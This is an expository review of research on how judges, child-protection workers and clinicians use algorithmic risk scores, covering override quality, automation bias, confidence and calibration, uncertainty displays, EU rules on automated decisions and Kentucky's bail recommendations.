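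A trial planned in several Korean hospitals may provide better evidence on cardiac arrest. It will randomize the order in which groups of wards start using a prediction system (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*). Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a South Korean medical AI company.

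## Do people know when to follow an estimate and when to override it?

A doctor who ignores a mortality score may be losing useful information, or may have noticed something about the patient that the score leaves out. Researchers can't tell which from trials that compare average results with and without an aid. They have to look at the cases where the person and the tool disagreed and find out which was right.

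An override helps when the person has relevant information that the tool doesn't use. A Colorado child-protection team that investigates a low-scoring family after a clear report of sexual abuse is using information that the score leaves out. An override does harm when the person reacts to something that has little to do with the risk, or gives extra weight to something the score already includes. Suppose a tool puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 30 percent, partly because of two old warrants. A judge who sees the warrants in the file and raises the estimate to 40 percent because of them has counted them twice.

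New York City's judges may be overriding the city's release tool because of factors it already includes. According to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), the tool recommended release without bail or conditions for 79 percent of people charged with a violent felony from 2021 to 2023, and judges granted it to 25 percent. For misdemeanors, the figures were 92 and 78 percent. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that judges followed these recommendations more often when the person had no earlier warrants, although the tool had already taken criminal history into account.

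A judge who agreed with all of the tool's predictions but accepted less risk than its designers did would also follow it mainly for people with clean records, so that pattern doesn't prove double counting. To find out whether judges are misjudging the risk, researchers have to separate the judges' predictions from the amount of risk they will accept.

### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

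Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between late 2016 and early 2020. The city's tool scores the risk of a missed court date and of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrest, about 16 percent of cases.

The judges paid attention to the tool. Their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where its recommendation switches from release to detention. But they released 54 percent of the people the tool would have detained, and detained 12 percent of those it would have released. These two kinds of override nearly cancelled out because the tool recommended release for far more people than detention. The judges disagreed with the tool much more about whom to release than about how many, releasing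 83 percent of defendants when it recommended release for about 84 percent.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the 80 with the lowest risk scores had gone free instead. A judge who differs from the tool only in how much risk to accept will release those same 80 people. If more of the judge's 80 miss court or get arrested than the tool's 80, the judge was worse than the tool at ranking defendants by risk.

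The judge will have jailed some of the 80 lowest scorers, so we can't observe what they would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Angelova and colleagues relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released nearly all of the low scorers they saw. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble. They then fitted a straight line to the points to estimate that share at a release rate of 100 percent. The estimate was 13.8 percent for the people the tool would have released and 14.7 percent for all defendants. They repeated this at other scores until they had a figure to compare with every judge's.

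Without the straight line or some other assumption about the people in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anything from 0 to 98 percent. But the line didn't have to extend far beyond the data, because there were very lenient judges at most scores. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and beyond that point assumed the outcome most favorable to the judges, at least 87 percent still did worse than the tool.

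### Nine judges in ten did worse than the tool

Angelova and colleagues' main estimate, unchanged in the version they published in 2025, is that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate. On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed a court date or committed a new offence by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. They calculate that letting the tool choose whom to release, without changing how many, would prevent about 300 of these incidents a year.

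They also estimate that 69 percent of the judges would have done better by releasing people at random, but the evidence for this is weaker. The margin of error runs from roughly 41 to 97 percent. The estimate rests largely on the finding that 15.9 percent of released defendants got into trouble, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83 percent of defendants, those figures imply that only about 9 percent of the people in jail would have got into trouble if released, a lower rate than among the people the judges let go. But if the true figure for all defendants were 2 points higher, which is within the margin of error, the rate for the people in jail would be about 20 percent, and the judges would appear to do better than chance.

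The judges may have had aims other than low misconduct, as Virginia's judges did when they spared young defendants, even though the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within groups of defendants of similar age, race, education or seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of the judges did worse than the tool. Mercy towards the young can't explain why judges were also poor at ranking people of similar ages. The results also changed little when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

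Money bail is a bigger problem, since the study counts people as detained if they stayed in jail because they couldn't pay. Suppose a judge sets the same bail for two defendants and only the riskier one can pay it. In the data, the judge will appear to have released the riskier defendant and detained the safer one, even if the judge ranked their risks correctly. Some apparent errors in judging risk may therefore come from misjudging what defendants can afford.

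The result is also compatible with the Dane County trial, where the judge made fewer errors than the DMF would have. That comparison used the DMF's recommendations as they stood, and they called for cash bail too often. A tool can rank defendants well and still set its threshold in the wrong place. Angelova and colleagues removed the threshold from the comparison, so their finding is about ranking alone and doesn't show that judges should accept whatever action a local table attaches to a score.

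The gap would have been wider with a better tool. When the researchers replaced the city's simple point system with a machine-learning model like the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, the share of judges who did worse than the tool rose from 90 to 95 percent.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the tool, and this doesn't seem to have been luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When the rate of misconduct by defendants in a judge's earlier cases was 1 point higher than it would have been under the tool, the rate in the later cases was about 0.7 points higher on average.

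The records were too noisy to identify exactly which judges belonged to the 10 percent, so for further comparisons the researchers called a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90 percent probability that the judge did worse than the tool, and called everyone else "high-skill". The high-skill group must include some judges who were probably a little worse than the tool. Even so, high-skill judges lowered misconduct by an average of 1.5 points compared with the tool, while low-skill judges raised it by 3.5.

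The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges and at similar scores, so they didn't succeed by deferring to it more. Both groups also responded in much the same way to the facts the tool uses, such as prior arrests. Experience, political party and legal training didn't predict who would do well. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

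The groups differed in how they used information outside the tool. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the tool uses. If the judges had followed the habits the model described, the two groups would have performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so they must usually have had a good reason when they departed from habit. The others did worse than their model, so the extra facts they reacted to mostly misled them.

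Nearly all of those facts were in a report that the judges read before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient towards people charged with violence against an adult, even though that charge did predict misconduct.

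The two groups also attached different conditions to release, even for defendants with the same score:

| Condition | Better judges compared with the others, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Money bail | −9.9 | −19.7 to −0.1 |
| Pretrial supervision | +12.8 | +1.4 to +24.2 |
| Drug or alcohol conditions | +9.3 | +3.0 to +15.6 |
| No contact with the victim | +7.2 | +2.3 to +12.1 |
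| Mental health conditions | +1.3 | −0.9 to +3.5 |

Angelova and colleagues take this as a sign that the better judges understood what defendants needed, but it also suggests another explanation for their results. If drug treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders more of it will see less misconduct among released defendants without being any better at predicting who is dangerous. In the comparison with the tool, that reduction would look like a result of the judge's overrides.

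The researchers found one clear case of judges reacting to something irrelevant. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case had almost no bearing on the next defendant. Yet the judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts, though it was back to normal by the fourth. Most of the additional people detained were ones the tool recommended releasing, and misconduct barely changed. The release rate fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and hardly moved among the better ones. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between the groups is only borderline significant.

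In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, and less on demographics such as race. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the other judges to do the same. This might help, but a survey of 28 people can't show that those priorities caused the better results.

### Would more following help?

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by RAND, a US research institute, compares judges by how often they followed a tool's advice to release someone. Fifteen percent of the judges followed it less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who frequently followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants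 as judges who seldom did, but the recidivism rate was no higher among the defendants assigned to them.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the reluctant judges could release more people without endangering the public. Judges who departed from the recommendation often did so because they penalized criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool did. This looks like the double counting that New York's judges may also do, but judges would act the same way if they believed that serious charges deserve detention.

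The estimate depends on the two kinds of judges having seen similar defendants. They may not have, because the area a judge represented helped predict how often the judge followed the tool, and defendants may also differ between areas. It is also unclear how reluctant judges would respond if a court pressed them to comply. Ideally, they would comply first in the cases where they had the weakest reasons to object, but they might instead start with the cases where complying was least likely to cause them trouble.

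The two studies recommend following the tool for different reasons. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, judges already released most people, and the possible gain came from better choices about whom to release. In the RAND study, the gain came from releasing more people.

### When the displayed score was wrong

The best evidence in favor of human discretion comes from a software fault in the child-protection score that Allegheny County introduced in August 2016. Database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of some families' histories, which made those families' scores wrong. Nobody could ethically have given hotline workers wrong scores on purpose, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

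The comparison covers 11,802 reports up to the end of 2017. Workers responded to the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent among families with the highest correctly calculated risk of foster care placement.

The workers relied on more than the displayed score. Among families shown with a score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators also found more cause for concern in the families whose displayed score was too low, opening a case for more than half of those they visited, compared with 15 percent of the others.

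Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. There, a placement score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", which the worker could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66 percent of all families with this flag and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake, so they overrode the flag fairly often, and somewhat more often when it was wrong.

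De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers managed this because they could still see the underlying records and hear what the caller said. A worker might see a score based on zero past investigations while another screen listed the family's three. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers wonder whether people hired later, who had never screened a call without a score, would do as well. They also suggest that displaying the facts behind each score could have helped by exposing the false zeros, or hurt by persuading workers that they did not need to check the original records.

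The workers may not have recognized that the scores were faulty. They may have judged each family from the call and the records, and given the score only limited weight. Families with understated scores really were at higher risk, so anyone using other information would have investigated more of them.

Two years later, a reanalysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, also found signs of over-reliance. It adjusted for the correct score, the type of allegation and the individual worker. The odds of an investigation were about 20 percent lower when the fault had removed a mandatory flag that a family should have had, and roughly doubled when a flag appeared by mistake, though the second estimate is imprecise. The researchers call this a slight tendency towards automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without enough checking.

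In the same regression, the odds that workers would investigate a family were about 70 percent higher if its displayed score was too low than if it had the same true score and the software displayed it correctly. A falsely low score can hardly have made workers more worried, so the affected families must have differed in other ways. Perhaps they had longer or more complicated histories, which gave the software more chances to make errors. The researchers acknowledge that the fault did not affect families at random, and this result suggests that the workers' apparent skill at spotting errors partly reflects which families were affected.

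Sentencing in Maryland, where human error sometimes produced the wrong recommendation, provides similar evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Bushway and colleagues in which judges followed recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences but tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. People may be more likely to catch an error when they dislike the recommendation it produces.

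The Allegheny workers faced an easier test than the bail judges, which may be why they seem much better at this. They had to improve on a score with pieces missing, whereas the judges' score was working properly. The workers also had information from the phone call, which the tool did not use. The judges had a report of about a page, and the tool had already used much of it.

This suggests keeping a human check against gross errors even where routine overrides do harm. In practice, it is hard to let people correct those errors without also letting them override good scores.

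### Can people tell how accurate they are?

To override well, people need some idea of when their own judgment is better than the tool's. Green and Chen tested whether people can tell in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They recruited laypeople online to predict either whether defendants would break the terms of pretrial release or whether loan applicants would repay, and varied how they presented the tool's estimate.

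Green and Chen set three standards. First, people should predict more accurately with the tool than without it. Second, they should be able to judge how accurate they and the tool are, and rely on the tool more when it is more accurate. Third, they should respond to it without bias by race or other sensitive traits. Almost every way of presenting the estimate met the first standard, but none met the other two. Participants could not judge the quality of their own predictions or the tool's, and they relied on it about as much when it was wrong as when it was right.

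People can improve without knowing when to trust the tool. Someone who moves a third of the way towards every estimate will become more accurate on average, so long as the tool is usually closer to the truth than they are. Suppose the right answer is 40 percent and the person's first guess is 20. If the tool's estimate is 38, moving a third of the way brings the person to 26, which is better. If the tool's estimate is 5, the same habit takes the person down to 15, which is worse. An improvement in average accuracy therefore doesn't show that people are catching any of the tool's mistakes.

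The participants were not judges or loan officers, and they couldn't look up a family's records as the Allegheny workers could. They might have learned to tell good estimates from bad ones with experience and feedback. Bail judges get little feedback, because they can't see what the defendants they detained would have done if released. In Angelova and colleagues' data, years on the bench made no difference to how well a judge's overrides turned out.

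### Scores as a justification

Officials have to defend their decisions, so they have reasons besides accuracy to follow or ignore a score.

Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, or 44 percent of those who handled pretrial hearings there. Most had doubts about the scores but used them in some cases and not others. One judge said that the court sometimes cited a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. If the victim wanted the defendant locked up, the judge could say that the court had to be guided by the assessment. In the hearings that Esthappan watched, judges often began by saying that a statistically validated tool guided their decisions. When the score was inconvenient, they began with "despite" and briefly explained why they were departing from it.

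Lack of time was another reason to use the scores. One judge normally checked whether the facts justified a high score, but found the score most useful after rushing into court without having read the file, which is also when a judge is least able to notice that a score is wrong.

Judges also rejected both high and low scores. One described a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack cocaine, whose high score came from a long criminal history. She thought the score exaggerated the danger. Months later, Esthappan saw the same judge detain a man with a low score who had been carrying a gun with an extended magazine. The tools in these courts did not count weapons, so she may have been adding information they lacked. She may also have been reacting to how frightening the gun was, which isn't evidence that the man would offend while awaiting trial. Esthappan's interviews can't settle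 this, because he didn't track what the defendants did afterwards.

The interviews do show that these judges, like Virginia's, had more to fear politically from a mistaken release than from a needless detention. Some dreaded ending up in the newspaper. If judges respond to these incentives, public attention should make them more likely to follow recommendations to detain.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail decisions around partisan elections in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Just before the vote, judges who were up for reelection became much more likely to follow the tool's advice to detain high-risk defendants, and they went back to normal soon afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests changed little. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny won't make judges use the tool more effectively, though laboratory research had given some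 reason to hope that people who must answer for their decisions would check a machine more carefully.

The lack of an effect on misconduct is not surprising, though. According to the study's appendix, Angelova and colleagues studied 17 judges facing reelection and 38 who were not, and the tool recommended detention in only 20 percent of cases. If the judges facing reelection had detained an extra 10 of every 100 high-risk defendants, that would have affected only 2 in every 100 defendants overall, most of whom would probably have avoided misconduct if released. The study provides much stronger evidence that the judges' motives changed than that following the tool was useless.

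Some judges don't use the scores even to justify their decisions. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, describes judges who overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing tool and called it "worthless" and "a waste of time". Officials don't necessarily defer to a number just because a computer produced it.

### Legal rules that rely on a human check

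European law treats human involvement as a protection, so it matters whether the human is really deciding. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

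The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by having one firm calculate the score and another sign the refusal. Under the ruling, an official's signature doesn't by itself exempt a score from the law's restrictions.

It also makes the law depend on something difficult to measure. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse the loan. That is strong evidence that banks' decisions agree with the scores, but the Dane County trial showed that people can agree with a score without relying on it. To find out how strongly someone relies on a score, a court would ideally know what that person does without it. Few lenders or agencies will have such evidence unless they have run a trial or their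 software has broken down.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for many high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest.

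The power to override an estimate is the easiest of these requirements to meet, but it guarantees very little. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode the tool in 18 percent of cases, mostly to bad effect. More usefully, Allegheny's workers had access to the original records and a caller's account that the tool had never processed. People are more likely to catch a tool's mistakes if they have a separate source of information and enough time to consult it.

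## Do risk estimates make decisions easier, or people more confident?

Checking a score against the original records takes time and effort, so an aid can improve a decision while making it harder to reach. An aid can also make people more confident without improving their decisions. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to measure how hard a decision is, how confident people are in it, and whether they are right often enough to justify that confidence.

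### Difficulty, confidence and calibration

Researchers measure difficulty by timing people, or by asking how much effort a decision took or how torn they felt. The NASA Task Load Index, a common measure of effort, averages people's ratings of six things, such as mental demand and frustration, into a score from 0 to 100. Feeling torn is usually called decisional conflict. *Instruments to assess the perception of physicians in the decision-making process* lists a decisional conflict questionnaire for clinicians, which Dolan adapted in 1999 from one for patients. In *Decisional conflict of physicians during the decision-making process*, German and Belgian doctors choosing a treatment for a simulated cancer patient answered a related questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 100, with anything above 37.5 counting as high conflict.

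Confidence is how sure people are that they are right, which they usually report as a rating or a percentage. Calibration is how well that confidence matches their accuracy. People who say they are 80 percent sure should be right in about 80 of every 100 such cases. The simplest measure is

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are correct

A social worker who is 80 percent sure on average but right 65 percent of the time is overconfident by 15 points. This average gap can hide offsetting errors, such as being too sure about some families and not sure enough about others. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) avoids this problem by using expected calibration error. Researchers calculate it by grouping answers by stated confidence, measuring the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging those sizes.

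Most field trials measure none of this. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early paper on the Dane County trial, examines whether the PSA helps judges prevent new crimes and missed court dates without being needlessly harsh. If the judge had found every case easier with the PSA but made the same decisions, the trial's results would not have changed. Selective labels also make calibration hard to measure in court.

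### What clinicians report

Clinicians who use prognostic models often say the models reassure them. *Facilitators and Barriers of the Use of Prognostic Models* (Hu, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of models for strokes, brain injuries and other neurological emergencies. In six of the studies, clinicians said a model supported their own judgment. Some felt surer about discharging patients, and the models gave less experienced clinicians a sense of "grounding". Nine studies reported that models helped clinicians talk to patients and families.

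This is evidence of what clinicians think, and much of it concerns tools they had not used in their daily work. Only 5 of the 15 studies evaluated a model that a hospital or practice had introduced. The number of studies that mention reassurance doesn't show how many clinicians felt it, or how strongly. Reassurance may also come with extra work. In one of the studies, six Chinese doctors tried a tool that assessed the risks of a stroke treatment, and reported more confidence but also more data entry.

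Studies that measure people's confidence before and after they see a risk estimate mostly find an increase. *A UK prospective multicentre decision impact, decision conflict and economic evaluation* reports that oncologists who received a genetic test score for breast cancer patients became more confident about chemotherapy in 55 percent of 664 cases and less confident in 12 percent. In *Impact of a Cellular Host-Response Sepsis Diagnostic on Clinical Decision Making*, clinicians judged written cases of possible sepsis, and the share with high confidence rose from 53.1 to 63.1 percent when they saw the result of a new blood test.

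But these were laboratory tests, which gave doctors new facts about the patient. A risk-prediction aid usually combines facts the doctor could already see, so it gives less reason for extra confidence. In *An AI-Powered Clinical Decision Support System to Predict Flares in Rheumatoid Arthritis*, a small pilot of a computed estimate, doctors' average confidence rose only from 3.5 to 3.7, which could be chance. The doctors did not all choose the same treatment in any case, with or without the estimate.

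Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) report the most complete measurements in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. They asked 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics to assess ten patients each, five with the tool and five without it.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Clinicians measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 |
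| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 16 |
| Seconds per case | 113 | 118 | 12 |
| Correct assessments | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 |

Only the changes in workload and confidence are statistically significant. The work felt easier but was no faster. The tool also charted each patient's history and summarized it in words, so the risk estimate may have contributed little to the fall in workload. A clear chart without a prediction might have reduced workload as much.

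### When reassurance is a fault

Suppose a doctor is 70 percent sure, on average, about sending patients home, and is right 70 percent of the time. An aid raises the doctor's confidence to 85 percent. If the doctor also becomes right 85 percent of the time, the extra confidence is useful because it reduces worry and perhaps avoids some needless tests. If the doctor is still right only 70 percent of the time, the extra confidence is harmful because the doctor may skip a check that would have caught a mistake. Reassurance without better accuracy helps only people who were not confident enough before, such as a doctor who was right 85 percent of the time but felt 70 percent sure.

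It is unclear which of these happened in the study by Zhu and colleagues. The 10-point rise in accuracy amounts to 29 correct assessments out of 40 instead of 25. Among the three junior clinicians in that comparison, correct assessments fell from 11 out of 15 to 9, while confidence across all seven juniors in the study rose from 3.00 to 3.69. A hospital should worry most about confidence rising while accuracy falls, but a difference of two cases is no evidence that this happened.

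Feeling sure isn't a reliable sign of being right. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* reports that therapists correctly predicted whether patients would stop injuring themselves 63 percent of the time, with no detectable link between their confidence and their accuracy. Neither improved as they treated more patients.

Consulting an aid last may also reassure people too easily. In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), nine of ten physicians said they would start with the patient's information, compare their thinking with a standard medical algorithm, and then use the AI's recommendation as a final check. This protects their independence, but if the AI relies on the same facts and has the same blind spots as they do, its agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

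### Overconfidence as a reason to ignore an aid

Confidence also affects whether people consult an aid. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked people to play lawyers predicting potential jurors' views. Participants were given five facts about each of a series of real survey respondents, such as age and religious attendance, and predicted whether that person thought terminally ill people should be allowed to end their lives. Many of them could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, which was right in about 74 percent of new cases.

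In the first experiment, with 114 students, those who had the button used it in well under half of the cases. They were right 65 percent of the time, a little more often than students without it, but were about 76 percent sure on average. Afterwards, they estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. The average guess was 49 percent among students who had learned the correct answers during practice and 61 percent among the others. Both groups had been right in about a quarter of those cases.

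Learning the correct answers during practice didn't reduce overconfidence during the task. In a second experiment, Sieck and Arkes tried a graph comparing each person's confidence with their accuracy, but that didn't reduce it either. To make the graph harder to ignore, they had participants in a third experiment recall their average confidence and accuracy from it, then work out how far to adjust their confidence. These participants then consulted the equation in 68 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for people who got no feedback. They were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the no-feedback group.

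This is good evidence that feedback about overconfidence can make people use an aid more. It is less clear that lower confidence was the reason, because both groups were 74 percent sure on average in the final test. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 10 points to 6 because the group with feedback got more answers right. Sieck and Arkes had expected that confidence might not fall in this test, since the equation's predictions came with a confidence figure, about 75 percent on average, that people who looked at it could adopt. In a separate check without the equation, the feedback did lower confidence, from 74.6 to 71.1 percent.

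People also neglect aids for reasons other than overconfidence. In Sieck and Arkes's first experiment, students with a more negative attitude to statistics consulted the equation less. In the second, the researchers prompted some participants to think about how well they had done when they disagreed with the equation. Those participants later consulted it more often, perhaps because they had got used to looking at it, but they were just as overconfident.

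### How a score can make a case harder

A decision is usually hardest when the estimated risk is close to the decision threshold. Suppose a judge would detain anyone with at least a 30 percent chance of a new arrest, and puts a defendant's chance at 10 percent, which makes release an easy choice. The judge then sees a risk score of 45 percent and raises the estimate to 28 percent. The judge will still release the defendant, but the decision is harder. If the score is accurate, the judge is better informed and has good reason to feel less sure. The same score would make the decision easier for a judge who started at 30 percent and moved to 40.

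A contradiction also takes time to resolve. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, senior clinicians took an average of 132 seconds per case with the tool and 114 without it, though the difference could be due to chance. The seniors inspected individual points on the risk chart much more often than the three juniors whose screens the researchers recorded. One doctor found the tool useful for highlighting sodium and a hormone she didn't normally focus on, and said she would look into the research. But another described a summary that flagged digestive disease in a patient whose recorded value for it was zero, and said a doctor can't trust a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense.

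Someone who is sure a score is wrong may still have to justify ignoring it, as Allegheny County's hotline workers did when they refused a mandatory investigation. Some clinicians in the review by Hu and colleagues worried about who would be responsible if they didn't follow a model and something went wrong. Others found it a burden to manage families' expectations when a model suggested a treatment the hospital couldn't provide.

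Risk scores may also make decisions easier. Grimon and Mills think that scores freed Colorado's teams to concentrate on the new allegation, and a decision may feel easier if a score reduces the blame the decision-maker would face for a mistake. Without measurements of time, effort or conflict among judges and child-protection workers, there is little basis for saying which effects are larger.

### What people prefer to see, and what changes their judgment

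Pennsylvania's sentencing commission tested different ways of displaying a risk score before introducing it. In *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016) asked 200 judges, prosecutors, public defenders, probation officers and other court staff to estimate six real offenders' chances of being arrested again within three years. Participants based their first estimates on a one-page summary, then saw the risk score and could revise their estimates. Some saw only the total score, while others also saw some or all of the points that made it up. The rearrest rate for each score appeared in either a graph or a table.

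Participants changed 45 percent of their estimates, usually by a small amount. The largest shift was for a drug offender whose score corresponded to a 26 percent rearrest rate. The average estimate for this offender fell from 63.7 to 50.1 percent, about a third of the way to the tool's figure.

The amount of detail made no detectable difference to these estimates. The choice between a graph and a table mattered only for the two burglaries, where it had small effects in opposite directions. Yet when participants compared all the displays at the end, they clearly preferred full detail and graphs, and rated the detailed versions easier to understand. An agency that asked its staff which display they prefer would therefore not learn which one improves their judgment. The experiment may have been too small to detect modest effects, and only 21 percent of the people invited took part.

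Other format changes do matter. Ruback and colleagues cite research in which people saw more danger in "1 in 10" than in "10 percent". Parikh and colleagues found that oncologists' forecasts improved with a range of months, but not with a comparison to other patients alone.

Displays usually leave out how uncertain the estimate is. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) argues that one person's estimated risk can vary greatly with the choice of model and the population it was built from, and that larger datasets alone won't fix this. If one reasonable model gives a patient a 10 percent risk and another gives 30 percent, a doctor whose threshold for treatment is 20 percent would treat the patient or not depending on which number the software displayed.

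Showing people how uncertain a forecast is can make them less confident even if they don't understand the uncertainty. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, gave 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, forecasts of staff absences and of how much nursing care patients would need. When the researchers added a shaded band for the range of likely values, average confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Staff still identified the days when the schedule needed changing almost perfectly, though the software highlighted those days for them. They were poor at reading the bands. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.38 at finding the days when the forecast of care needs was most certain, and 0.31 at finding the days when the forecast of absences was least certain. Confidence was not clearly related to performance.

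In a separate task, staff who were more confident accepted fewer of the AI's scheduling suggestions. This fits the idea that confident people neglect aids, but the staff rated their confidence after deciding, so rejecting the suggestions might have made them more confident.

*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) tested how doubts about a forecast affect choices. In the first experiment, 296 members of the public decided whether to shut off an electrical circuit in case high winds caused a fire. Participants earned 5 cents for a correct choice, paid 2 cents for each shutoff, and lost 10 cents if they left the power on and the wind crossed the danger line. A missed danger left them 13 cents worse off than a correct shutoff, and a needless shutoff left them 7 cents worse off than leaving the power on. They should have shut off the power, by the threshold formula,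 when the chance of danger was above 7/(7 + 13), or 35 percent.

Some forecasts carried a note that the forecaster had low confidence in them. The note made people more likely to shut off the power when the forecast chance of danger was 25 percent, but less likely when it was 50 or 75 percent. A general increase in caution would have led to more shutoffs at all three levels. People may instead have believed that 25 percent was too low and 75 percent too high, or the note may just have made their choices more random. A second experiment with 314 people produced broadly the same pattern.

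In both directions, the note pushed people towards the choice that paid less on average. That doesn't show that such warnings are harmful, because the outcomes followed the displayed percentages regardless of the note. With a real forecast, low confidence might be a good reason to distrust the number. The participants were not professionals, and neither they nor the hospital staff were judging the risk posed by a person. These experiments did not test whether a judge who saw "25 percent, low confidence" would become more likely to detain someone.

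## What policy does a risk score carry, reveal or hide?

A judge who sees a 25 percent risk still has to decide how much risk is too much. In many places, somebody has already given an answer by attaching a recommendation to each score or by calling everyone above a certain score "high risk". These are policy choices, even when they appear in the same report as the prediction.

### What Kentucky's recommendation added

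Kentucky gave judges access to defendants' risk levels before it recommended how to use them. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and could mention whether the state's checklist rated the person low, moderate or high risk. The judge set bail within a few minutes. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. Judges could still require money bail if they gave the officer a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

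The checklist stayed the same, so Albright could study the recommendation separately from the prediction behind it. If recommendations affect judges only by informing them about risk, this one should have changed nothing, since judges already had the risk level. The study covers about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. It excludes offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests.

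Albright first compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, before and after the law. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who didn't have to post money rose 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. The increase appeared at every score the recommendation covered.

Albright also compared defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. The checklist gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, and the high-risk label began at 14. Someone with 13 points was barely different from someone with 14, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation only for the person with 13. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges waived money bail just below each line than just above it.

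| Line between labels | What changed at the line | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | The label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | The label only | 7.9 | 9.9 |

Even before the law, judges were more lenient just below the high-risk line. They may have been responding to the word "moderate", and fewer of those defendants had a felony conviction. Subtracting the gap before the law from the gap after it removes both influences and leaves 6.2 percentage points. Judges waived money bail for 16 percent of defendants who scored 14, so the increase is almost 40 percent.

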